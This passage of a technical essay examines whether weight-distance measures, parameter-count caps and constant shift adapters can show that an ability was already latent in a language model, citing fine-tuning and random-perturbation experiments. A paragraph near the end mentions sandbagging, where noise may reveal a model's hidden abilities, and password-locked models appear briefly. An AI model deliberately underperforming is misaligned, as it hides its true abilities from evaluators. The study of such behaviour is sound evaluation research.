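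The obvious distance between two classes is the gap between their closest members. But classes can curve, so two classes may both come close to a third in different places while staying far from each other. The direct gap between them could then exceed the sum of the other two, which a distance shouldn't allow. Roy and colleagues therefore use chains of jumps:

> d = the smallest possible total of ‖p₁ − q₁‖ + … + ‖pₙ − qₙ‖

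The first jump starts in one class and the last ends in the other. Moving to another member of the same class between jumps adds nothing to the distance.

Unfortunately, free movement within a class includes movement to copies with very unequal weights. From (1, 1) we can slide along ab = 1 to (1,000, 0.001), then jump to (1,000, 0.002), which doubles the function and adds only 0.001 to the total distance. Sliding further before the jump makes the jump shorter, so we can bring the total as close to zero as we like. The same is true for any two positive values of ab.

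In a Llama-style model, shrinking the matrices and enlarging the normalization scales has the same effect. If we ignore the tiny constant in the normalization step, the class of an untrained model is then at distance zero from the class of the best chess player the architecture allows. The trivialization problem returns for every network under class distance, whereas under ordinary Euclidean distance it returned only for conveniently scaled copies.

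A theorem by Roy and colleagues seems to contradict this. It implies that two classes are close in this sense exactly when they are close in a distance based on outputs, which for their Gaussian case amounts to the Fisher metric. But the proof assumes that one limit on how fast the outputs change with the weights holds for all weights. In the two-weight network this rate is √(a² + b²), which has no upper limit. Roy and colleagues note that the assumption holds for standard activation functions if the weights stay within a ball of fixed radius. With a radius of 10, the distance from ab = 1 to ab = 2 is about 0.1, and with a radius of 100 it is about 0.01. An evaluator would have to choose the radius as well as ε, and could get either verdict by changing the radius.

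Measuring the jumps with the Fisher metric would solve the problem, because it gives a distance of 1 no matter where the jump takes place. But the classes would then be unnecessary, because a move within a class already has zero Fisher length.

Class distance works better for permutations and rotations, because they preserve Euclidean length and so can't be used to shrink a gap without limit. If an evaluator groups together only networks related by these transformations, a rotated copy of an instruct model is as close to its base model as the unrotated one is, instead of 141 per cent away. The evaluator still has to find the best match, and rescaling remains a problem.

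### Measuring from a standard representative

An evaluator could pick one member of each class and measure the distance between those members, instead of comparing whole classes. A natural choice is the copy with the smallest Euclidean norm. For the two-weight network with ab = 1, minimising a² + b² gives (1, 1). The evaluator would replace the copies (2, 0.5), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01) with (1, 1) before measuring, so they would all get the same result.

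| Distance to the doubled function | From (1, 1) | From (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.586 | 0.100 |
| Fisher path length | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean, between classes | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean, from the smallest-norm copy | 0.586 | 0.586 |

For a layer of ReLU units, the smallest-norm rescaling makes each unit's incoming and outgoing weights equal in norm. If the incoming norm is 8 and the outgoing norm is 2, halving the first and doubling the second makes both 4, and the sum of squares falls from 68 to 32. In deeper networks, balancing one layer can unbalance the layers next to it, so the evaluator has to repeat the process until the weights stop changing. Permutations and rotations don't change the norm, so several copies of the network share the smallest norm, but the choice between them can't affect the test's result.

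Language models are harder to compare this way. In a Llama-style model, an evaluator can keep shrinking the matrices that write to the residual stream without changing the outputs, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the normalization layers, so there is no smallest copy to measure from. An evaluator could require those matrices to have a total norm of 1, but that value is arbitrary and affects every distance measured afterwards.

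The standard form can also depend on the units of the input. If the two-weight network receives 100 centimetres instead of 1 metre, ab must be 0.01 to give the same output. The smallest-norm copy is then (0.1, 0.1), and its distance to the doubled function is 0.0586, a tenth of the distance when the input is in metres, while the Fisher length is 1 in either unit.

A more serious problem for hidden abilities is that the smallest-norm copy of a network can lack them. The network in the earlier example has a complete chess-playing part but multiplies that part's signal by zero. The weights in that part add to the norm without affecting the function, so the smallest-norm copy sets them to zero. Restoring the ability from that copy means building it again from nothing. A password-locked model is less vulnerable to this problem because its ability still appears on prompts that contain the password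 and is therefore part of its function.

### Close functions with distant weights

Networks with similar outputs can have very different weights, even when the weights are in a standard form. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove this in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*. Close weights give close functions, but the reverse fails for every activation function in practical use. They construct networks whose outputs shrink towards zero on every input in a bounded region, while every set of weights that produces those outputs grows without limit. Choosing different weights for the same function doesn't help, because every choice ends up far from any fixed set of weights that gives zero output.

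The trick is to make functions that are tiny but very steep. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, give a small example with two inputs and two hidden units:

> g(x₁, x₂) = k · max(0, kx₁) − k · max(0, kx₁ − x₂/k²)

The two terms nearly cancel. For inputs between −1 and 1, g never exceeds 1/k in size, but its slope is k² in a narrow region where only one unit is active. With k = 100, the function stays within 0.01 of zero, and any weights that produce it in this architecture include one of at least 100 in size. A network with all its weights at zero gives nearly the same outputs, but the weight distance between the two networks is at least 100.

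The Fisher metric agrees with the output distance here. Starting from zero weights, we can first set the incoming weights, which doesn't affect the output because the outgoing weights are still zero, and then raise the outgoing weights. If the output again has variance 1, the whole path is at most 0.01 long.

Berner and colleagues also found conditions under which a function close to a network's own can be produced by weights close to that network's weights. Their result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The incoming and outgoing weights of each unit must balance, no two units may have incoming weights that point in the same direction, and a further condition rules out opposite directions. The comparison of functions must also include their slopes. If the slopes of two such functions differ by at most s, some set of weights that produces the second function differs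 from the first network's weights by at most 4√s in any single weight. For a slope difference of 0.0001, that limit is 0.04.

This theorem comes closest to a mathematical defence of using a standard representative. Its conditions don't reduce what the networks can learn, provided they have two constant inputs and one extra hidden unit. But it covers only shallow networks, and it requires similar slopes, which is much stricter than requiring similar outputs on reference data.

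### The limits of the Fisher metric

Of these repairs, the Fisher metric handles the two-weight example best, but the formula ½ δᵀFδ is reliable only for small steps. At (1, 1), it assigns zero length to any step that raises a and lowers b by the same amount, including the step to (2, 0), where the output is zero.

The same thing happens in larger networks. Roy and colleagues made random changes to a network with 44,000 weights that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. One method computed its matrix once, at the trained weights, and took a single large step, moving furthest in the directions that, according to the matrix, would barely change the network's output. Average accuracy was 15 per cent, not far above chance. Another method took many small steps, recomputed the matrix along the way and avoided such directions, and accuracy was 99 per cent. The methods differ in other ways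 too, so step size doesn't explain the whole gap, but a low Fisher length at the starting point clearly did not ensure that the network stayed accurate.

For large steps, the quadratic Fisher approximation to KL divergence depends on the coordinates used for the weights. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of a correct answer from one in a million to 50 per cent, which is a forward KL of 0.69 nats. The approximation gives 125,000 nats if the model's only weight is that probability, but 0.0001 nats if the weight is its log-odds.

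Adding up small steps removes this inconsistency, but path length has a weakness of its own as a measure of new abilities. With two possible outcomes, the shortest path between the probabilities p and q has length

> 2 · |arcsin √q − arcsin √p|

Raising the probability that a model shows an ability from one in a billion to 50 per cent takes a length of 1.57, and raising it from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes 1.37. These lengths are nearly the same, although showing an ability once in a hundred attempts is much better evidence of existing skill than showing it once in a billion. Reverse KL separates the two cases well, giving 9.7 and 1.6 nats.

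The length of a known step δ can be computed without the whole of F, because δᵀFδ is the average of (gᵀδ)², which needs only the rate of change along δ. Finding the shortest path to a model that passes the test is far harder, since it means searching over paths through billions of dimensions. In large networks F also gives many directions zero length, so it has no inverse, and methods that need one usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix. This adds a Euclidean term to the distance, so rescaling the weights can change the measured length, though it can never bring it below the Fisher length.

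The last difficulty, and the most serious for a capability test, is that the Fisher metric depends on the choice of reference data, just as output divergence does, because F is an average over reference inputs. If a network has enough spare units, someone can build the chess module described earlier in them while their outgoing weights are zero, and then raise those weights. If the reference data contains no chess positions, the whole path has a Fisher length of exactly zero, so even a cap of zero would allow it.

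## Limiting the number or the form of the changes

The chess module that satisfies a limit on output divergence or Fisher length would still take many weights to build. An evaluator could therefore limit how many numbers fine-tuning may change, or what kind of change it may make, whatever its size, instead of measuring distance. Neither limit needs reference data, and the evaluator can set either one before training starts.

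Limiting the number of changed weights fits the intuition that an ability needs a mechanism in the network. Connecting an existing mechanism might require changing only a few weights, while building one requires changing many. In the network that multiplies its chess signal by zero, only one weight has to change, even if it has to become very large.

### What to count

Counting changes can mean counting the weights that end up different or the numbers that training adjusts. These counts can differ greatly with a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers, but adding BA generally changes all 16.8 million weights in W.

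Researchers usually count the adjusted numbers. Chunyuan Li and colleagues did so in 2018 to measure what they called intrinsic dimension. Their method adjusts only k numbers, written z, and spreads them over all the weights with a fixed random matrix P:

> θ′ = θ + Pz

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest k for which training restricted to a k-dimensional subspace of the weights works nearly as well as usual. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta used low intrinsic dimension to explain why fine-tuning language models is effective, and LoRA followed in 2021.

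The evaluator has to fix P before looking at the task. Suppose a network with weights θ* plays excellent chess, and the evaluator picks θ* − θ as the only direction of change. Training then adjusts a single number t in θ + t(θ* − θ), and t = 1 gives θ*. If the evaluator can choose the direction freely, training can therefore reach any weights from any starting weights by changing one number.

Counting the changed weights rules out that trick, since θ* − θ changes nearly all of them. But the choice of which weights to change also carries information. Specifying 100 weights out of 7 billion takes about 2,700 bits, or 27 bits per weight, which is more than the 16 bits typically used to store the weight itself.

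Panigrahi and colleagues copied the fine-tuned values of 0.01 per cent of the weights onto a base model and kept over 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) recount in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. A training procedure had selected those weights, so the selection itself may encode part of what the model learned. Choosing at random which weights to train, before training begins, avoids this problem.

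### Rescaling, permutation and rotation

Rescaling a network doesn't affect the number of changed weights, because multiplying a weight's old and new values by the same positive factor doesn't change whether they are equal. Permutation only moves the changed weights to new positions. The count is therefore the same for the unevenly scaled copies that made Euclidean distance unreliable.

Rotation affects the number of changed weights. If fine-tuning changes one weight in W by δ, the matching change in a rotated copy is δ times a row of the rotation matrix, which generally alters all 4,096 weights in a row. A cap of 100 changed weights would allow the change in one copy and forbid it in the other, although the two networks behave identically.

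The rank of a change is more robust. Rescaling, permutation, rotation and the mixing of queries and keys all multiply the weight matrix and the change to it by the same invertible matrices, which doesn't alter the rank of the change. The resulting copies of the network therefore either all meet a limit on rank or all exceed it.

### How few numbers are enough

According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Closing 95 per cent of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families. These figures are upper limits on the number needed, since a better training method might need fewer.

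A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed. Because the curve is smooth, there is no obvious place to set a cap. With a cap of 100 parameters, perhaps half of the improvement would be attributed to the original model, and with a cap of 10,000, nearly all of it.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the few directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly and recombines them through fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only how much each random matrix contributes. Layers can share these adjustable values, so the number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

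On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 13 trained numbers brought the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91 per cent, and 120 brought it to 95. The size of the gain is unclear. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76 per cent in this experiment but 88.2 per cent in a later table, so the 13 numbers added either 15 points or fewer than 4. The later experiments also include harder tests, on which the gains were larger:

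| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 numbers closed about two-thirds of the gap to full training. (The first and last rows come from another group's work, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap.)

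Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. That is plausible, but the experiments include no model known to lack the ability. The closest comparison is between model families, where Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

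The result also depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning of the same Qwen model reached only 83 per cent on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84 with 120. Morris and colleagues explain that a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit, nearly all of it relevant, while a worked solution also contains many irrelevant details that supervised training teaches the model to reproduce. The bounded criterion is met if at least one permitted change passes the test, so the reinforcement learning result is the relevant one. An evaluator who had tried only supervised training would have greatly overestimated how many numbers must change.

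### How much one number can hold

Capping the number of weights that may change does not limit what a network can be taught unless the precision of each weight is also limited. Suppose part of a network reads the binary digits of one of its weights, w. To teach the network the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, we can set the digits of w to the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the answers yes, no, yes, yes, w is 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875 in decimal.

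To answer question n, the network doubles w a total of n − 1 times, dropping the whole-number part each time, and checks whether the result is at least 0.5. For the second question, doubling w gives 1.375, which leaves 0.375, so the answer is no. With unlimited precision, w could encode the answers to a million questions, or the digits of every weight in a chess network. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a decoder, but someone could build one on purpose, and changing w alone could then make the network give any list of answers.

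Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits in total, so they allow at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of a model. Suppose an evaluator fixes the base model and TinyLoRA's random matrices, then draws a random answer key for 1,000 questions with four options each. Any one version has a probability of at most about 2⁻¹³⁷² of scoring 90 per cent or more. The probability that at least one version does so is therefore at most about 2⁻¹¹⁶⁴, so in practice no setting of the 13 numbers can memorise the key, whatever the base model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly uses the small size of TinyLoRA updates to prove limits on how much worse a trained model can do on new problems than on its training problems.

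Training uses only part of the available precision. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so a sequence contained 704 bits that pretraining could not help predict. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95.

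The number of bits an adapter stores per parameter depends on which layers it is attached to. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters on the MLP layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while adapters of about the same size on the attention layers stored 0.53. Adapters on a randomly initialized network stored about as much as adapters on a pretrained one when training could also adjust the overall scale of the network's outputs.

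This gives a count an advantage over weight distance, because an evaluator can estimate in advance how much arbitrary material fits under the cap. At 3.4 bits each, 1,000 trained numbers would hold fewer than five of the random sequences. (This is an extrapolation, since the smallest LoRA adapter on that model had about 12,000 numbers.)

But a useful new skill can have a short description. The rules of a new card game might fill a page of 3,000 characters. A good language model needs roughly one bit per character to encode English, so about 3,000 bits could specify the game. If a model that already plays other card games well could learn this one by adjusting 1,000 numbers, then under a cap of 1,000 adjustments, we would count the game among the original model's abilities even though it didn't exist when the model's training ended.

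Counting bits directly, for example with the excess description length that Donoway and colleagues propose, avoids the precision objection but not the problem of short skills. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In the cases it tested, a cap set between the two amounts would therefore allow eliciting but not teaching.

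### One constant vector per layer

Gröger and colleagues limit the form of the change much more tightly than LoRA does. Their shift adapter adds one trained vector to the model's activations after each layer, the same for every prompt and token. None of the models they tested has weights in that position, so the change fits the bounded criterion only if we treat the vectors as extra weights that start at zero.

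On 17 tasks, including common-sense questions, news classification, law and medicine, 18 language models averaged 0.620 accuracy without an adapter, 0.745 with a rank-8 LoRA and 0.746 with the shift adapter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has 43,008 trained parameters and the LoRA has 9.2 million.

Full fine-tuning reached only 0.718, but it ran for only 500 steps. It can reproduce any LoRA update, so with enough training it should do at least as well as LoRA. The comparison therefore shows what brief fine-tuning achieves rather than the most that each method can achieve. The gains also varied by task, with accuracy rising from 0.51 to 0.985 on DBpedia, which involves sorting articles by topic, but only from 0.89 to 0.915 on SciQ, a set of school science questions. Some of the gain in classification may come from learning which labels to use.

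Gröger and colleagues argue that with a shift adapter, the base model must do all the work that depends on the input. Let h(x) and h(y) be the internal numbers for two prompts after some layer, and let b be the vector added there. Then

> (h(x) + b) − (h(y) + b) = h(x) − h(y)

The shift leaves the difference between the prompts unchanged, so any difference between two answers has to come from the frozen layers. A LoRA adapter instead adds BA times its input, which varies with the prompt, so it can create differences that the base model didn't compute.

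The shift can still change how later layers respond to an existing difference. A ReLU unit that receives −1 for one prompt and −2 for another outputs zero for both. After a shift of 3, it receives 2 and 1 and outputs those values unchanged, so later layers can respond to the difference. The weights that do so were already in the network, which is why Gröger and colleagues describe the shift as bringing out a capacity that the base model holds "in potentiality".

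They also split what trained LoRA adapters add into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. The average alone kept 85 per cent of LoRA's gain on the 17 tasks, and the remainder alone kept 61 per cent. The constant part is therefore enough for most of the gain but not necessary for it.

### Ciphers and lookup tables

If a constant vector could bring out only what the base model already has, it should fail on tasks that depend on an arbitrary rule. Gröger and colleagues tried two such tasks, with rules that pretraining can't have supplied. In the cipher task, the model replaces the first letter of its input according to a fixed substitution. In the lookup task, it answers with the word assigned to that letter in a table of 26 unrelated words.

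The average part of a LoRA adapter kept 84 per cent of the gain on the cipher and 64 per cent on the lookup table, compared with 92 per cent on tasks such as copying the input. But shift adapters trained directly on the two rules learned both, with about 80 per cent correct on the cipher and 86 on the table. With larger tables, the number of entries they answered correctly peaked at 216 for a table of 300 and fell to 115 for a table of 500, while a LoRA got 95 per cent of the 500 right.

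A constant vector can therefore memorise about 200 arbitrary pairs, the kind of taught material that a limit on change ought to exclude. The vector seems both to make the model answer as if it were looking up an entry and to supply the entry. In a further experiment, the researchers separated the part of the vector common to many tables from the part specific to one. With only the common part, the model still answered as if it were looking up an entry, but it invented the entry 98 per cent of the time.

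Gröger and colleagues add a second condition to deal with memorising. A capacity counts as already present if a constant vector works on inputs outside the training set, and as memorised if the gain appears only on the training items. A shift adapter trained on 8 of the 26 letters in the lookup table answered 28 per cent of prompts beginning with those letters and 0.1 per cent of prompts beginning with the other 18. Training on eight examples of a style, such as answering in French or as a pirate, gave 59 per cent of the full gain on new prompts.

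The second condition, though, separates cases much better than the form of the change does. A rank-8 LoRA trained on the same 8 letters showed the same pattern, scoring 48 per cent on those letters and zero on the others. The result also depends on what the evaluator treats as new. In another experiment, a shift adapter learned an arbitrary rule about first letters and answered perfectly on words absent from its training data, because their first letters had appeared there. An evaluator who held out words instead of letters would conclude that the base model already had the rule.

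Better evidence for limiting the form of the changes comes from cases where a shift fails on new inputs and LoRA succeeds. Under one rule, the answer was the number of vowels in a list of made-up words, modulo 3, so chance accuracy was 33 per cent. On Llama-3.2-3B, a rank-64 LoRA reached 55 per cent and the shift adapter 37 per cent. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, they reached 52 and 36 per cent. Before training any adapter, the researchers had tested whether a simple linear classifier could read the answer from the base model's activations. Over 24 combinations of rule and model, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the shift adapter's.

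The other case comes from OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published snapshots from its pretraining. The task was to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a LoRA could make the model use 40 to 42 of them, while a shift adapter could make it use 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter could make it use 38 to 41.

LoRA gives almost the same result for the two snapshots, while the shift adapter gives clearly different results. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the capacity formed between the two snapshots. The early model might instead have already had much of the capacity in a form that no constant vector can bring out, and the experiment can't rule that out without independent evidence of the early model's capacity.

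### Constants in random networks, and very long vectors

Changing only constants can have a much larger effect in a very wide network. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) considers networks with one hidden layer and fixed random weights, in which training adjusts only the biases, the constants added to each hidden unit's input. It proves that if the layer is wide enough, such a network can almost certainly approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. A wide random layer is very likely to contain units close to the ones a target network needs, and strongly negative biases switch off the others.

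The proof requires enormous widths, but in experiments by Williams and colleagues, a single random network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks, with a separate set of biases for each. On most of the tasks, it did about as well on new images as a fully trained network of the same size. The trivialization problem therefore returns for wide enough networks if the limit allows any change to biases. This random network would count as already having all seven skills, even if they were tested on new inputs.

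Shift adapters have less freedom. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a shift has 4,096 numbers per layer, but the next layer has more than three times as many hidden units, so the shift can't set each unit's constant separately. This restriction comes from the small number of trained values, and it would weaken in an architecture with more trained values per hidden unit.

Limiting the form of a change also does not limit its size. Suppose we multiply the vector b by a very large number c. The next normalization step divides h(x) + cb by its size, so the result approaches the direction of b whatever the prompt was, and the model gives nearly the same output every time. The change is still one constant vector, but the output divergence from the original model is huge on almost any reference data.

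Gröger and colleagues measured a milder version by lengthening shifts they had trained to produce four styles of answer. On a scale where the base model scores zero, the average score was 0.43 at the trained length, 0.14 at twice that length and about zero at four times that length.

Side effects were small at the trained length. When the researchers tested each of their 17 task adapters on the other 16 tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points, the same as for a random vector of equal length. However, a model's answers can change even when its accuracy does not. To be sure that the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same, an evaluator would still have to limit output divergence, which again requires choosing reference data.

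## What weight distance predicts in experiments

Many objections to weight distance rely on networks that someone would have to rescale or construct on purpose. Weight distance could still be a good guide to models produced by ordinary training, and two groups of experiments bear on this. In the first, researchers randomly change a pretrained model's weights and check whether the model improves at some task. In the second, they train a model to lose some knowledge and check whether the distance its weights moved predicts how easily the knowledge returns.

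### Random steps from the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made perturbed copies of language models by adding noise to every weight at once:

> θ′ = θ + σ · ε

Here ε is a list of independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1, one for each weight. With σ = 0.005, a typical weight moves up or down by about 0.005. Gan and Isola define the solution density as the chance that such a step raises the model's score by at least a margin m:

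> δ(m) = probability that score(θ + σε) ≥ score(θ) + m

If 30 out of 500 perturbed copies beat the original by 5 points or more, the density at a margin of 5 points is 6 per cent.

They measured this for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, the share of copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0 per cent for the smallest model to 64 per cent for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent. A copy that the noise barely affected can count as a success here, so part of the rise may only mean that larger models tolerate noise better. But the share also rose with model size when a copy had to beat the original by at least 5 points, which tolerance alone can't explain.

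Most of the copies were specialists. Across seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, the steps that most improved performance on one task tended to reduce it on others. As the models got larger, the copies' rankings on different tasks agreed less.

Gan and Isola found a similar pattern in a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. When the network had been trained on several types of curve, some of its 1,000 perturbed copies continued a straight line better than the original did. None of the perturbed copies of an untrained network improved on the original, even with much larger noise. A network trained only on straight lines was already almost perfect at them, which left almost no room for improvement.

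Density therefore separates trained networks from untrained ones, which the bare condition "there is some θ′" does not. But rescaling the weights can change the density. In the two-weight network, suppose the task is to raise the output from 1 to at least 1.5 and σ is 0.1. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of random steps from (1, 1) succeed, compared with about 31 per cent from (10, 0.1), which computes the same function.

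### Random search against gradient training

Gan and Isola also used the noise as a training method. They sampled 5,000 perturbed copies with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, tested each on 200 training examples, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to each new question by vote. They compared this with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that follow the gradient, and with evolution strategies, which repeatedly try random perturbations and move the weights towards those that scored well. All the methods used the same amount of training computation.

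| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Random search, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, classifying chemical reactions | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |

(The figures are percentages correct, for the instruction-tuned version of each model.)

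The comparison in the table favours random search, which gets 50 votes per question while the other methods give one answer. When the other three also got 50 votes, each reached about 79 per cent on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B. Random search did much worse when it kept only the best copy of the model.

The bounded criterion requires a single setting of the weights, so a vote among 50 models doesn't meet it either. The evolution-strategies result on Llama-3.1-8B meets it if the cap is wide enough, since a single model went from 11 to 60 per cent. An evaluator who had tried only PPO and GRPO with this budget would have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

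Much of the improvement comes from better formatting. Gan and Isola divided Qwen2.5-3B's gains on GSM8K between questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format and questions that it had got wrong. Format fixes added 19.0 percentage points and newly solved problems added 12.3, so formatting accounted for about three-fifths of the gain. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56 per cent, far below the 79.8 in the table, so the two experiments probably differed in how strictly they marked format.

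They also considered whether the noise was undoing sandbagging, since Tice and colleagues had reported in 2025 that noise can reveal a model's hidden abilities. They think it was not, because random search also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose published training data and methods include nothing meant to make it underperform.

### How long a random step is

Gan and Isola describe the better models as lying in the neighbourhood of the pretrained weights. That is a fair description of what happens to each weight, but the steps are very long in total. The L2 length of a random step is about σ√d, where d is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights and σ = 0.005,

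> 0.005 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 418

The length of a step hardly varies because it combines so many independent draws. Nearly every step ends within 0.01 of the same distance from the pretrained weights, so the sample covers a thin shell around them and no points closer in. The same σ gives a length of about 112 for a model with 0.5 billion weights and 894 for one with 32 billion. The larger models had the higher density even though their steps were eight times as long.

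*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained a model on four tasks in a row, once with GRPO and once with evolution strategies. The two methods reached similar accuracy when used to train on a single task, but evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did.

| Change | L2 length |
|---|---|
| GRPO, after one task | 1.00 |
| GRPO, after four tasks | 1.84 |
| Evolution strategies, after one task | 87 |
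| Evolution strategies, after four tasks | 173 |
| One random step, σ = 0.001, 7 billion weights | 84 |
| One random step, σ = 0.005, 7 billion weights | 418 |

The last two rows are only roughly comparable with the others, because length grows with model size. Relative distance gives a similar impression. If a model's weights have a typical size of 0.02, noise of 0.005 changes them by 25 per cent, which is more than instruction tuning changed any model Wang measured.

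Such long steps do so little damage because nearly all of their length goes into directions that matter little for the task. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random step is almost at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. A step 418 long typically moves only 0.005 along the direction in which GRPO moved the weights by 1. Out of 5,000 such steps, the one that goes furthest in that direction moves only about 0.018. Gan and Isola suggest something similar, citing Liang and colleagues' finding that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning.

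The evolution-strategies figures also look like undirected movement. The distance after four tasks is almost exactly twice the distance after one. A random walk would produce this doubling because its distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas steady movement in one direction would quadruple the distance. The evidence is only suggestive, because well-directed updates for four unrelated tasks could also double the distance if they were at right angles to one another.

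*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how much of the weight movement is necessary. In four models, between 78 and 93 per cent of the changed weights had moved by no more than 0.0015, and undoing all of these small changes preserved most of the gain. Most of the changed weights therefore didn't need to change to preserve most of the gain. This doesn't show how much of the L2 length was unnecessary, because the larger changes contribute far more to it per weight. In Llama-3.2-3B, the largest change that GRPO made to any weight was 0.00024, about a twentieth of the change that Gan and Isola's noise makes to a typical weight.

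The extra movement may still have side effects. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) measured an even larger gap, with evolution strategies moving the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO after 500 iterations. The paper links these larger updates, which change far more of the weights than GRPO's do, to the loss of earlier skills.

These lengths make it hard to choose ε. A cap of 2 would allow the GRPO updates and exclude all the random steps. A cap of 418 would allow the random steps, but it would also let an evaluator train with GRPO until the weights had moved more than 200 times as far as they did in four tasks. That much training could plausibly teach a model a great deal. So the finding that better models are common at a distance of 418 gives little support to the idea that a small weight distance indicates an existing ability.

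### The same gains with frozen weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains from random search and then removed parts of the procedure to find out which ones mattered. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6 per cent on Countdown, and random search raised this to 90.8. Adding noise to only one block recovered much of the gain, whichever block they chose. Noise in a single component of the first block recovered at least 85 per cent of the gain.

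They then left the weights alone altogether. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Dufour and colleagues added a random number to each token's logit and kept these numbers fixed at every step and for every question. If the original probability of token v is p(v), the new one is proportional to

> p(v) · exp(σ · ε_v)

One copy might use "therefore" more and "so" less in everything it writes. As before, they tested many perturbed copies on a small set of examples, kept the best 50 and took a vote among them. They also tried taking 50 votes by ordinary sampling from the unchanged model, with no selection, and using a single model whose weights were the average of the 50 selected copies.

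| Task (OLMo-3-7B-Instruct) | Original | Noise in weights, 50 votes | Noise in logits, 50 votes | Ordinary sampling, 50 votes | Average of selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| Python programming | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.1 |

There were 5,000 draws of weight noise to choose from, but only 1,000 of logit noise. With equal numbers of draws, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three of the other six.

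On a strong model, then, most of the gain comes from taking many varied answers and voting. Selection matters more for weak models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at most 34.3 per cent with ordinary sampling and voting, compared with 37.4 per cent with random search.

The last column is the most relevant to the bounded criterion, because it describes a single model. Averaging 50 independent steps cancels most of the noise and leaves a step about a seventh as long, but it would keep any useful direction the selected copies shared. The averaged model was hardly better than the original, and on MATH-500 it was slightly worse.

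The results suggest that the pretrained model could already solve these problems at a weight distance of zero by voting over 50 attempts. This fits Gan and Isola's view that the model gained most of the ability in pretraining, but it removes a reason to think that weight distance measures how accessible an ability is.

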